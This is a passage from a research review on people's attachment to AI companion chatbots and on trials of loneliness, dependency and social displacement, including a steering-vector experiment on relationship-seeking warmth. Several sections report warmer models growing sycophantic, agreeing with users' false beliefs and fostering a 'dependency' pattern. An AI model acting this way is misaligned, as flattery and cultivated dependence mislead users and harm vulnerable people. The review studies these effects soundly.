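The comparison with a blanket is arguably unfair, because a blanket cannot answer a question or help someone through a bad night. When Luka changed Replika, users lost conversations adapted to them and a partner they had spent months shaping. Those losses don't depend on whether Replika cared. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, which De Freitas cites, 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Such reports cannot show what would have happened otherwise, but some of these students may have had nobody else to turn to. People who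 mock these mourners overlook that a bond can be among the most important in a person's life without being a friendship.

### Replika users on Reddit and in interviews

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, identified Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika". It compared their posts in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The study matched 1,984 of these users with similar people in three comparison groups, drawn from forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants, and forums about films or cute animals.

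After Replika users joined the forums, their posts focused more on other people, as measured by the researchers' software. Their posts also contained more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, relative to all three comparison groups. For example, the share of posts that sounded lonely rose by about half a percentage point relative to those groups.

That is a small difference, and it doesn't necessarily mean that Replika users became lonelier. The study's table suggests that their lonely language hardly changed, while it declined in the other groups. The table does show an increase in suicidal language among Replika users. Some of the apparent interest in other people may also come from posts about Replika, since a user who writes about "her" day with her companion sounds much like someone writing about a friend.

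Yuan and colleagues chose users from forum posts made between January 2023 and February 2025, a period that includes Replika's removal of erotic role-play. Many people may have posted for the first time because they were upset about the removal. If so, part of the distress came from losing a companion rather than from having one. The researchers mention the removal but do not discuss this possibility among the study's limitations. They do acknowledge that the study cannot establish cause and effect, since a bereavement or break-up could lead someone both to Replika and to sadder posts.

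The researchers also interviewed 18 people in the United States who used companion apps. One man used his app to practise for a conversation with a friend because he and the friend kept running out of things to say. Another user learned from talking to Replika that she made decisions too quickly. But she also saw little need for friends any more, saying "I feel like Replika is enough for me". When she tried to put human company first, she usually ended up in bed chatting with Replika. In HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, suggests that effortless support makes human relationships seem more demanding.

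An attachment scale would probably have recorded this woman's bond as strong and comforting, but it would not have shown that she had stopped looking for friends, which matters more for judging whether she was doing well.

### What an attachment score can justify

If many users are strongly attached to a chatbot, its maker can expect that withdrawing it suddenly will hurt them. That expected harm is enough to give the company a duty of care, whether or not the chatbot was a friend. A nursing home that planned to take away a resident's robotic seal would have a similar duty to prepare her.

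Some evidence suggests that letting users go back and supporting them through a change would help. In the experiment on cold companions, people with the option to go back mourned less, though still more than people whose companion had stayed the same. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to companion products. Users' posts showed more anxiety, stress and suicidal language immediately after the disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse where users had little support.

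*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had designed an ending for these relationships. It recommends advance notice, a gradual wind-down, readable copies of old conversations and a clear farewell. By that standard, OpenAI did better in 2026, when it gave users fifteen days' notice, than in August 2025, when it gave none.

Users' strong attachment to a product does not show that the company should keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. Users might protest just as loudly even if the model were harming some of them. Their attachment would then be a reason to withdraw it carefully, with help for the people most likely to suffer, but not to keep it running.

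A higher attachment score doesn't necessarily mean a better relationship. De Freitas points out that an unreliable attachment figure can make people anxious, so they seek closeness and reassurance more intensely. If a company kept changing its AI companions without warning, its users might therefore become more distressed at every separation, and a scale that counted distress as attachment would record a stronger bond.

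## A trial that varied how far an AI sought a relationship

Replika and GPT-4o users chose their chatbots, and many posted about them because they were upset. Their posts can't show whether friendlier chatbots make people more attached or people who attach easily pick friendlier chatbots. To find out, researchers need to randomly assign how friendly each person's chatbot is and follow everyone for several weeks.

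Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, varied how far an AI sought a relationship in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They released the paper as a preprint in December 2025 and later revised it. A journal had probably not published it by November 2026, when Zhao, Wang and colleagues still cited it by its 2025 date in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, their report on a trial of giving up AI assistants.

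The trial uses a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure a person takes in an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a person can want something without liking it, as when a gambler keeps returning to a machine he no longer enjoys. In milder cases, such as heavy phone use, the habit may only take time away from sleep, exercise or other people. A count of visits can't distinguish liking from wanting, because it includes gamblers who no longer enjoy the machine as well as those who do.

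### Setting the warmth with a steering vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Between one layer and the next, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. If *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the vector, the next layer receives:

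*h* + λ*v*

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how strongly the vector is applied. At 0 the model behaves as it normally would. At +1 the researchers add the vector, which makes the model act warm, personal and eager for a relationship. At −1 they subtract it, which makes the model act cold and formal.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of test cases, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. A relationship-seeking reply might include humour, claims to have feelings or a past, or signs of a personal interest in the user. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more probable and the other kind less probable, and subtracting it did the opposite. The researchers applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

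The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, even at strengths beyond those used in the trial. In a separate test, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

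The vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its average sycophancy score from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar when they retrained five other models to sound warmer. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), the warm versions made 10 to 30% more mistakes on important topics and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. The warm models in Kirk's trial were therefore probably more agreeable too. The trial can't separate attachment to warmth from attachment to agreement, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that users can be drawn to both.

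### Four weeks of conversations

The main study began with 2,028 adults, recruited to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to the model every weekday for four weeks, for 5 to 10 minutes at a time, and 1,820 of them reached the final session. The researchers assigned three things at random:

- Intensity was one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), with about 400 people at each.
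- Topic was either emotional and personal matters, such as health and relationships, or debates about UK policy.
- Memory was either on, in which case the model received summaries of earlier conversations, or off.

In a second study, 1,506 people had the same kinds of conversation in a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

After every conversation in the main study, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the model was. Each Friday they answered questions about attachment. The main question, which the researchers used to measure wanting, asked how far participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness, which the researchers combined into scores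 for emotional and social health.

The table compares the two warm settings (+0.5 and +1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). Differences are in points on a 100-point scale, except those for the health scores, which are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +5.4 | Warm model's lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
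| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with the warm model |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with the warm model |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusting for the start |
| Emotional health | −0.02 SD (not significant) | Compared at the end, adjusting for the start |
| Social health | +0.05 SD (not significant) | Compared at the end, adjusting for the start |

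The warm model's lead in engagingness shrank partly because participants tired of it a little, but at least as much because they came to find the cold model more engaging. The warm model's rating fell by 0.17 points a session, or about three points out of a hundred over twenty sessions, while the cold model's rose by 0.19 points a session.

Separation distress rose by an average of about two points a week, but mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a weekend break, but in the fourth it meant the end of daily access. Someone whose attachment stayed the same all month might well have reported more sadness on the last Friday. The six-point difference between warm and cold is better evidence than the rise over time, because both groups faced the same ending and the researchers assigned them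 at random.

Sadness at stopping also differs slightly from a drive to continue. Participants couldn't show such a drive by using the model more, because the researchers fixed the schedule and paid them to keep to it. The answers about future companionship come closer to measuring wanting in the usual sense. A month of sessions with the warm model affected those answers, but a single session had no detectable effect on them a month later.

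The researchers also measured attachment by whether participants said goodbye. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or spend unpaid time on a farewell. In the main study 44% stayed to say goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-session study. Those who stayed in the main study had reported much more separation distress than those who left (66 against 36). The warm and cold settings did not differ significantly on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, perhaps out of curiosity about how it would respond. Of those who did, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other settings.

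Participants felt less understood as the weeks went by, which concerned Kirk and colleagues more than falling appeal and growing attachment did. They didn't regard those two trends as worrying in themselves, because excitement often fades in a good human relationship while understanding deepens. On average, the warm model's users still felt more understood than the cold model's users. They also placed their model 14 points nearer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although most people's ratings stayed closer to "tool". The warm model's users were also more inclined to say that AI systems seem conscious.

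All these differences came from adding the same vector, a list of numbers, to the same model. The researchers trained the vector on signs of personal interest and did not reward acting for the user's good. Even if a chatbot can have goodwill, as Weijers and Munn think, we would still need evidence that the warm version had more of it, and its users did not find it more helpful.

The health results make a large average effect over the month unlikely in either direction. The 95% confidence intervals run from −0.10 to 0.06 SD for emotional health and from −0.04 to 0.13 SD for social health. Warm replies improved mood slightly right after a conversation, by about three points, but this benefit shrank over the month.

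The topic of conversation mattered a little more: people who discussed their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (a difference of 0.09 SD). To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only a single session. Those who discussed policy for a month did better than their single-session counterparts, while those who discussed feelings did about the same. The researchers suggest that people who discussed feelings may have missed a benefit they could have had from other conversations. But they did not assign people at random to the one-month or single-session study, so other differences between the people in the two studies may explain this result. The comparison of goodbye rates has the same weakness.

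### The dose curve

With five settings instead of two, the researchers could also ask whether more warmth always produces more attachment. They fitted a curve to each outcome, which in simplified form is:

outcome = *a* + *b*λ + *c*λ² + *d*λ³

If only *b* mattered, the curve would be a straight line. For both liking and attachment, *b* was positive while *c* and *d* were negative, so the curve rises through the middle of the range and bends down at the warm end. Attachment was highest at about +0.5, and models warmer than that put some people off. The trial tested only five settings, so it can't locate the peak exactly, but it does show that the peak is below the warmest setting.

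Commercial models are fairly close to this peak. Kirk and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score relationship-seeking in replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model from 2025 matched the steered Llama at λ = 0.27. This comparison is rough because it relies on single replies graded by another AI.

If the curve is about right, the typical model in 2025 was on its rising part. A company that made such a model slightly warmer would see users rate it more highly and become more attached to it. If the company went much too far, users would like the model less, and their lower ratings would give the company a reason to reverse the change. User feedback can therefore protect people from an overbearing chatbot while leading the company to the setting that produces the most attachment.

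### Four patterns of liking and wanting

An average can hide opposite responses. Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trend in liking from daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and their trend in wanting from weekly ratings of separation distress. They then sorted participants by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% (aligned engagement) | 12.7% (satiation) |
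| Liking fell | 23.4% (dependency) | 19.1% (aligned disengagement) |

The largest group came to both like and want the model more, as people do with many good things in their lives. The most concerning group is the 23% who wanted the model more while liking it less. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk given the day the paper appeared, Gausen (2025) summarised the trial as showing that people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. That describes the 23% better than the participants as a whole.

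Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 29% of participants would have landed in the dependency group by chance. Only 23% did, so liking and wanting still tended to move together. The sorting also ignores the size of the changes, so someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point would count as showing dependency.

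"Dependency" is therefore a label for a pattern in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The review found that the studies did not demonstrate either true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

A better use of the pattern is to ask whether the warm model made it more common, since chance would affect the warm and cold groups alike. Kirk and colleagues express the answer as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to show the harmful outcome:

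number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 20 people who used a warm model rather than a cold one, about one more would show the dependency pattern, a difference in risk of 5 percentage points.

The number is 12 for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one, or about 83 more people per 1,000. Topic alone had a smaller effect. The number is 28 for emotional conversations compared with policy debates, or about 36 more people per 1,000.

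The figure of one user in 20 counts only the additional cases with the warm model, and many people show the pattern whichever model they use. If 210 of 1,000 people showed it with a cold model, for example, about 260 would show it with a warm one. The "harm" counted is the pattern itself, and the trial found no average damage to health from the warm model. The trial compared the warm model with a deliberately cold one that few companies would sell, so making an ordinary chatbot slightly warmer might add fewer cases.

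Participants with poorer social health at the start found the model less engaging than others did, yet reported a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. Those who already used AI heavily reported more reliance and more separation distress across the different versions of the model. The researchers found no reliable sign that the combination of warmth and emotional topics affected either group more than it affected other people.

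### Which setting a team would choose

A company that chose among the five settings by ratings from the first conversation would choose a warm one, because the warm model starts with an 11-point lead in engagingness. Most of that lead disappears within a month, but a test that ends on the first day would miss this. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers commonly use in training, overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking later.

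A more cautious company might wait four weeks and measure attachment instead. It would probably choose +0.5, and the choice would seem justified because separation distress was higher at the end of the month than at the beginning. But its users would feel less understood than they had in the first week, and their health would be no better than if they had talked to a cold model. Waiting longer, as XiaoIce's designers did, does not help, because the attachment score measures wanting but not liking.

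The warm setting may not be wrong, since it did no harm to health on average. People still found the warm model four points more engaging at the end of the month, and a slightly better mood after a conversation is worth something. A hedonist could reasonably prefer the warm model for these reasons, and so could many of the 45% whose liking and wanting rose together.

However, the company would also get more cases of the dependency pattern and a model more likely to agree with users when they are wrong, with no measurable improvement in helpfulness or in users' health. A company that cared mainly about its users' long-term welfare would have little reason to accept this tradeoff, and it could not detect the tradeoff from first-session ratings or attachment scores.

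It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial products. The researchers used one open model with text conversations on set topics, and a newer model might hold people's interest for longer or understand them better. Participants were adults paid to talk to it, while companion-app users choose their companion and often shape its character. The daily conversations totalled only about two or three hours over the month. Some people spend that long with a companion in one evening, and the trial can't show whether such use harms or helps them.

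## Trials of whether chatbots relieve loneliness or displace people

The steering-vector trial found no average effect on health, but everyone in it talked to an AI, so it could not show whether they would have been less lonely talking to another person or not using AI. Several other trials make those comparisons. Most measure loneliness, and some also check for displacement using participants' reports of how much time they spend with other people.

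### A supportive chatbot and a student chosen at random

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. They randomly assigned the students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, as UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes. One group texted a chatbot called Sam, another texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Before the trial and on day 15, everyone answered a standard questionnaire about feeling left out or lacking companionship.

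Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Li's team instructed it to listen, show empathy and act as a supportive friend. Fisher reports in *The human advantage we’re not leveraging* that the team also told it that it was not a human peer and should not press students to reveal things about themselves.

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student. It fell by about 2% among those who texted Sam, a chatbot, and by about the same amount among those who kept a journal. Without the journal group for comparison, the 2% drop among students who texted Sam might have looked like a small benefit of the chatbot.

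A percentage fall in a questionnaire score depends on where the scale starts. A drop from 2.0 to 1.82 is 9% on a scale that starts at 1, but if the scale started at 0, the same answers would score 1.0 and 0.82, a drop of 18%. The 9% therefore shows which group did better, but readers can't compare it with the standard deviations (SD) that other trials report.

The table also compares the two kinds of partner on other measures. The details of the messages come from Petrova (2026), *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, and the figures for continued contact from Fisher.

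| Measure | Sam | Another student |
|---|---|---|
| Messages exchanged per day | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| Student's negative mood | Lower than with journaling | Lower than with journaling |
| Empathy in the partner's messages | Higher | Lower |
| Empathy in the student's own messages | Lower | Higher |
| Loneliness after two weeks | Down about 2% | Down about 9% |
| Students still chatting after the trial | 14% | 33% |

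A company comparing Sam with the human partners would have found no difference in message counts and would have preferred Sam if it scored replies for empathy. Retention was better with the human partners, so an engagement metric can be informative when people are free to stop and nobody has optimised the system to keep them. The mood results were mixed. Metko, who summarised the trial for a science newsletter, reports that only the students with human partners gained in positive mood.

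It is less clear whether a closeness scale would have misled the company. It would have if students felt as close to Sam as to a human partner, but if they felt less close to Sam, the scale would have correctly favoured the humans. The empathy scores don't settle this because they come from an analysis of the messages, and a student can receive a very empathetic message without feeling close to the sender. Students showed Sam much less empathy and mostly stopped writing once the trial ended, which suggests that they did not regard it as an equal substitute for a person. The trial is therefore good evidence that supportive replies are not enough to reduce loneliness, but weak evidence about closeness.

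Li suspects that students with human partners benefited from giving support as well as receiving it. If so, reciprocity is a condition of friendship that also affects how people feel, and its effect can show up in one person's questionnaire answers. The trial did not test this explanation separately, and there are others. The student pairs met briefly in person at the start, which was impossible with Sam. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group or a volleyball game, and 37% of the students with human partners exchanged contact details. Li's team also suggest that a message from a busy student during exams means more than one from an always-available chatbot.

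The students also knew which kind of partner they had. In the Freiburg design, people read the same replies under different labels. Researchers could separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of the messages' content by repeating that design over two weeks instead of fifteen minutes.

Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and they lived among thousands of possible friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, thinks AI companions might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults. Fisher points out that the human pairs succeeded partly because researchers had introduced them and asked them to keep in touch, which hardly anyone does for lonely people outside a trial. The title of Li's thesis on the trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), is firmer than its abstract, which describes the result as "initial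 evidence", and the title of the later journal article is a question.

### A month of personal conversations in France

Sam did not make students lonelier than journaling did, but a much larger trial in France found that talking to an AI about personal matters increased loneliness. The trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), a working paper from the economics network CESifo, also found that participants who had such conversations became less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often.

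*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a trial of 12,365 adults. The researchers asked half of them to talk with an AI tool of their choice at least once a day for 28 days about their experiences, feelings, goals or concerns. The researchers never saw what participants wrote. Osmonbekov reports that participants enjoyed the conversations but spent less time in person with friends and family.

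The working paper's abstract describes the effects as "consistently adverse" without giving their size. They may be small, because a trial this large can detect very small differences. In the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the researchers calculated that having 8,000 people complete both surveys would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

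The pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, assumed that 20% of participants would drop out. A pilot with 1,000 people found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, but the main trial's result also depends on who left it. If contented people tired of the daily conversations and quit, those who remained would look lonelier even if the AI had no effect. The researchers planned to check how much such dropout could change their results.

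The control group lived as usual, including using AI as usual, and had no substitute task. The trial therefore compares a daily personal conversation with ordinary life, and does not show that the AI was the harmful part. Someone who wrote about their worries in a diary every evening for a month might also have ended up sadder. The journal group in the UBC trial helped to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of daily reflection, though writing one sentence a day allows much less brooding than a conversation does.

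Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues set out competing predictions. Talking with an AI might help people sort out their feelings and deal better with others, or it might replace human company and encourage people to dwell on their problems. The results fit the second pair of predictions. If the conversations caused the extra dinners alone, they more likely did so by affecting people's mood or motivation, because a short conversation takes too little time to make somebody miss dinner with a friend. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI may reinforce grievances and leave people a little less inclined to call someone or go out.

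Participants enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier on average, so a company that only asked users how pleasant their conversations were would have mistaken the result for a success. Osmonbekov writes that participants thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human. But the researchers' plan includes only a rating of personal conversations with AI, so the finding that people enjoyed them is better supported than the comparison with humans. The averages do not show that the people who enjoyed the conversations most were the ones who became lonelier.

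Participants in the trial talked to an AI because researchers had asked them to, and people who choose to do so may differ. Crédoc, a French research institute, found that 23% of people under 40 in France use an AI as psychological support, a friend or a romantic partner. These users have a more active social life than average, but their social life does not relieve their loneliness. This is evidence against the idea that people who confide in an AI generally have nobody to see. AI could still be displacing people, since these users might have been even more sociable without it.

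### What happened when people stopped using AI

Zhao and colleagues tested displacement the opposite way, by taking AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. They then blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. The one-day block made it less obvious which result the researchers expected, and less likely that dropout would differ between the groups.

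Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, enough to move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. This group also reported interacting with more people in person (a difference of 0.18 SD) and feeling better supported (0.10 SD). They did not work significantly more or less than the one-day group. Their mood and general wellbeing did not improve significantly, so the benefit seems to have been limited to their social lives.

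Few of these people had used ChatGPT as a friend. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations collected. Displacement therefore does not require a companion app. Someone who asks an AI how to fix a spreadsheet may skip a short chat with a colleague who knows the answer.

Participants' comments offer some support for this explanation. About 8% of the comments from the two-week group mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues instead of an AI. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from their devices, which might come from giving up almost any absorbing app. And 42% described little or no change, so the average benefit probably did not reach everyone.

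The number of minutes people had spent with AI each day did not predict who would become less lonely (the coefficient was 0.002), but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. A company would therefore not have found the users whose social lives had suffered by looking for the heaviest users.

Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was larger, at 0.16 SD, but this result is less secure. By then 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group were still answering, so differences in who stayed may explain part of it. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable or deliberately tried to. The trial excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, who may be the most attached to it.

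### Following users for a year

A trial that lasts a few weeks may end before a habit has changed someone's relationships. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys covered users' wellbeing, how large a part chatbots played in their lives, whether they used chatbots for companionship and how much they disclosed. The second also covered how much time they spent with other people in person.

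The researchers tested what they call a social displacement pathway, in which people who use chatbots more spend less time with others and have lower wellbeing as a result. They estimated its strength by multiplying two numbers:

indirect association = (link between use and time with people) × (link between time with people and wellbeing)

For intensity of use, the first number was −0.17, meaning that someone whose use was one SD above average spent 0.17 SD less time with other people. The second number was about 0.14. Multiplying the two shows that use one SD more intense went with wellbeing about 0.02 SD lower by this route. The result was statistically significant but very small, and the results for companionship and self-disclosure were about the same size.

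On Zhang and colleagues' estimates, less time with other people accounts for about a quarter of the link between intensity of chatbot use and lower wellbeing. That is too little to support their conclusion that it "mainly explained" the link. This pathway explained −0.02, and −0.06 remained after they took time with people into account, although the remaining link was not statistically significant.

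The direction of cause is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, along with chatbot use at that point. Heavy use may have led people to see their friends less, but the surveys would show the same pattern if users had turned to a chatbot after their closest friends moved away. Depression could also cause both heavy use and less time with people. If the researchers had also measured time with people in the first survey, they could have checked whether heavy users saw others less a year later than they had before. Use in the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing in the second once they accounted for earlier wellbeing and current use.

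Almost 63% of the original participants were missing from the second survey, though few of them seem to have refused. Around 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, so the researchers could not invite them back. Of those still on the site, more than nine in ten took part. The people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, and had reported lower wellbeing, than those who did not return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences by estimating each person's chance of returning, but this cannot remove the effect of differences they did not measure.

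Folk and Dunn, who also worked on the UBC trial, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries every three months for a year. Because they asked about both loneliness and social use of chatbots each time, they could test which came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they report that the answer depended on how they measured loneliness:

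- On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose chatbot use increased tended to become lonelier later.
- On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

The difference may arise because one measure changes faster than the other. Answers to a single question can reflect a bad month, whereas a broad measure of social connection changes slowly, leaving less change for chatbot use to predict. The single question might have detected an early effect that the broader measure missed, or chatbots might affect how isolated people feel without changing their relationships much.

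Folk told 404 Media that both effects on the single question were small. He cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be driving both. He and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory. Their best-supported result is that people who feel less connected turn to chatbots, and that alone would make chatbot users lonelier than average in any survey taken at one time.

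### Relief, no effect or harm

Other researchers have found that chatbots do relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with adults recruited online. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A helpful chatbot without empathy had a smaller effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. The passing of time and the novelty of the task were the same with every chatbot, so they can't explain the result. People who talked to an empathetic chatbot every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

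The following table sets these experiments beside the trials that lasted longer.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults recruited online | 15 minutes, or 15 minutes a day for a week | Another person, or less supportive chatbots | Fell after talking to the chatbot |
| Li | 296 new students | 2 weeks | Another student, or a journal | Chatbot no better than a journal |
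| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Fell slightly overall |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Rose |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | One day without AI | Fell more with two weeks off AI |

The experiments of De Freitas and colleagues are compatible with the UBC result, because the researchers asked about loneliness at different times. The UBC students also felt better after texting Sam. A person can feel less lonely after each of fourteen daily conversations and still be as lonely as ever on the fifteenth day. A better quarter of an hour every evening is still worth having, especially for someone who would otherwise spend it alone and miserable. But a company that surveys users only at the end of each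 conversation will measure just that temporary relief, and could easily mistake it for a lasting reduction in loneliness.

Duration can't be the whole explanation, because a three-week trial found no overall effect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. But the sample was small. A trial with 183 people has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 SD, by the same kind of calculation the French researchers used, or somewhat less if it adjusts for starting scores. It could easily have missed an effect in either direction as small as the 0.10 SD that Zhao and colleagues found.

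Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported a larger impact on their relationships. They consider this a possible cause for concern. But their main measure captured only the size of the impact, so the result suggests who is most affected but not whether they are better or worse off. Participants rated the effect on their social lives from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted how far each answer was from the neutral 4, so someone who found Replika very helpful scored the same as someone who found it very harmful.

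*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person a text version, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and also varied the topic of conversation. After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Because the trial had no comparison group that did not use AI, the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

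Their most widely reported result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how far to go beyond the five minutes, and their average daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month might have led someone both to talk to ChatGPT for longer and to become lonelier.

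The randomly assigned versions made less difference. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with a voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text. Those who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but also less dependent. Even these comparisons are not purely random, because the version affected how long people used ChatGPT. The engaging voice raised use from 4.4 to 6.2 minutes a day, so five minutes a day was fairly light use of that version but fairly heavy use of the text version.

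Personal conversation is common in the less favourable results. It made people slightly lonelier in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and the French participants who became lonelier had been asked to discuss personal matters every day. Perhaps dwelling on one's troubles contributes to loneliness, whether the listener is a person or a chatbot. However, Zhao and colleagues found an effect among people who mostly used AI for practical tasks, so this can't fully explain the results.

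The participants differed as well. New students and French adults with families have people to see, so a chatbot can take time or motivation away from seeing them. People who seldom see anybody have less contact to lose. Osmonbekov describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. A drop in loneliness after such a programme is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, as the UBC journal group illustrates, but the pilot involved the people Dunn thinks might benefit.

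But having few friends may also make heavy use more harmful. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford analysis of more than 1,000 Character.AI users. Among those with small offline networks, intensive use was associated with lower wellbeing, though this analysis could not separate cause from effect either. A randomised trial with isolated people would be more informative than another trial with students. It could compare a chatbot with regular contact from a volunteer and with no new contact. It would need to measure loneliness some time after the last conversation and count how often participants saw other people.

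Based on these trials, a supportive chatbot probably relieves loneliness for a short time but is unlikely to produce a large, lasting improvement in people who have other company. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker, and comes mainly from the French trial, whose effects may be very small, and from a trial in which people became slightly less lonely without AI. The evidence that chatbots displace people is somewhat better than the evidence that they harm wellbeing in general, because both of those trials found changes in how often participants were with others.

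Even these measures cover only one side of a relationship. When someone eats dinner alone, a friend or relative may be eating alone too, and Zhang and colleagues point out that these friends and relatives also lose company and support. The trials did not survey them unless they happened to be participants too. In the UBC trial, both students in each human pair were participants, so a conversation that eased loneliness for both could count twice in the results, while a conversation with Sam could help only one student.

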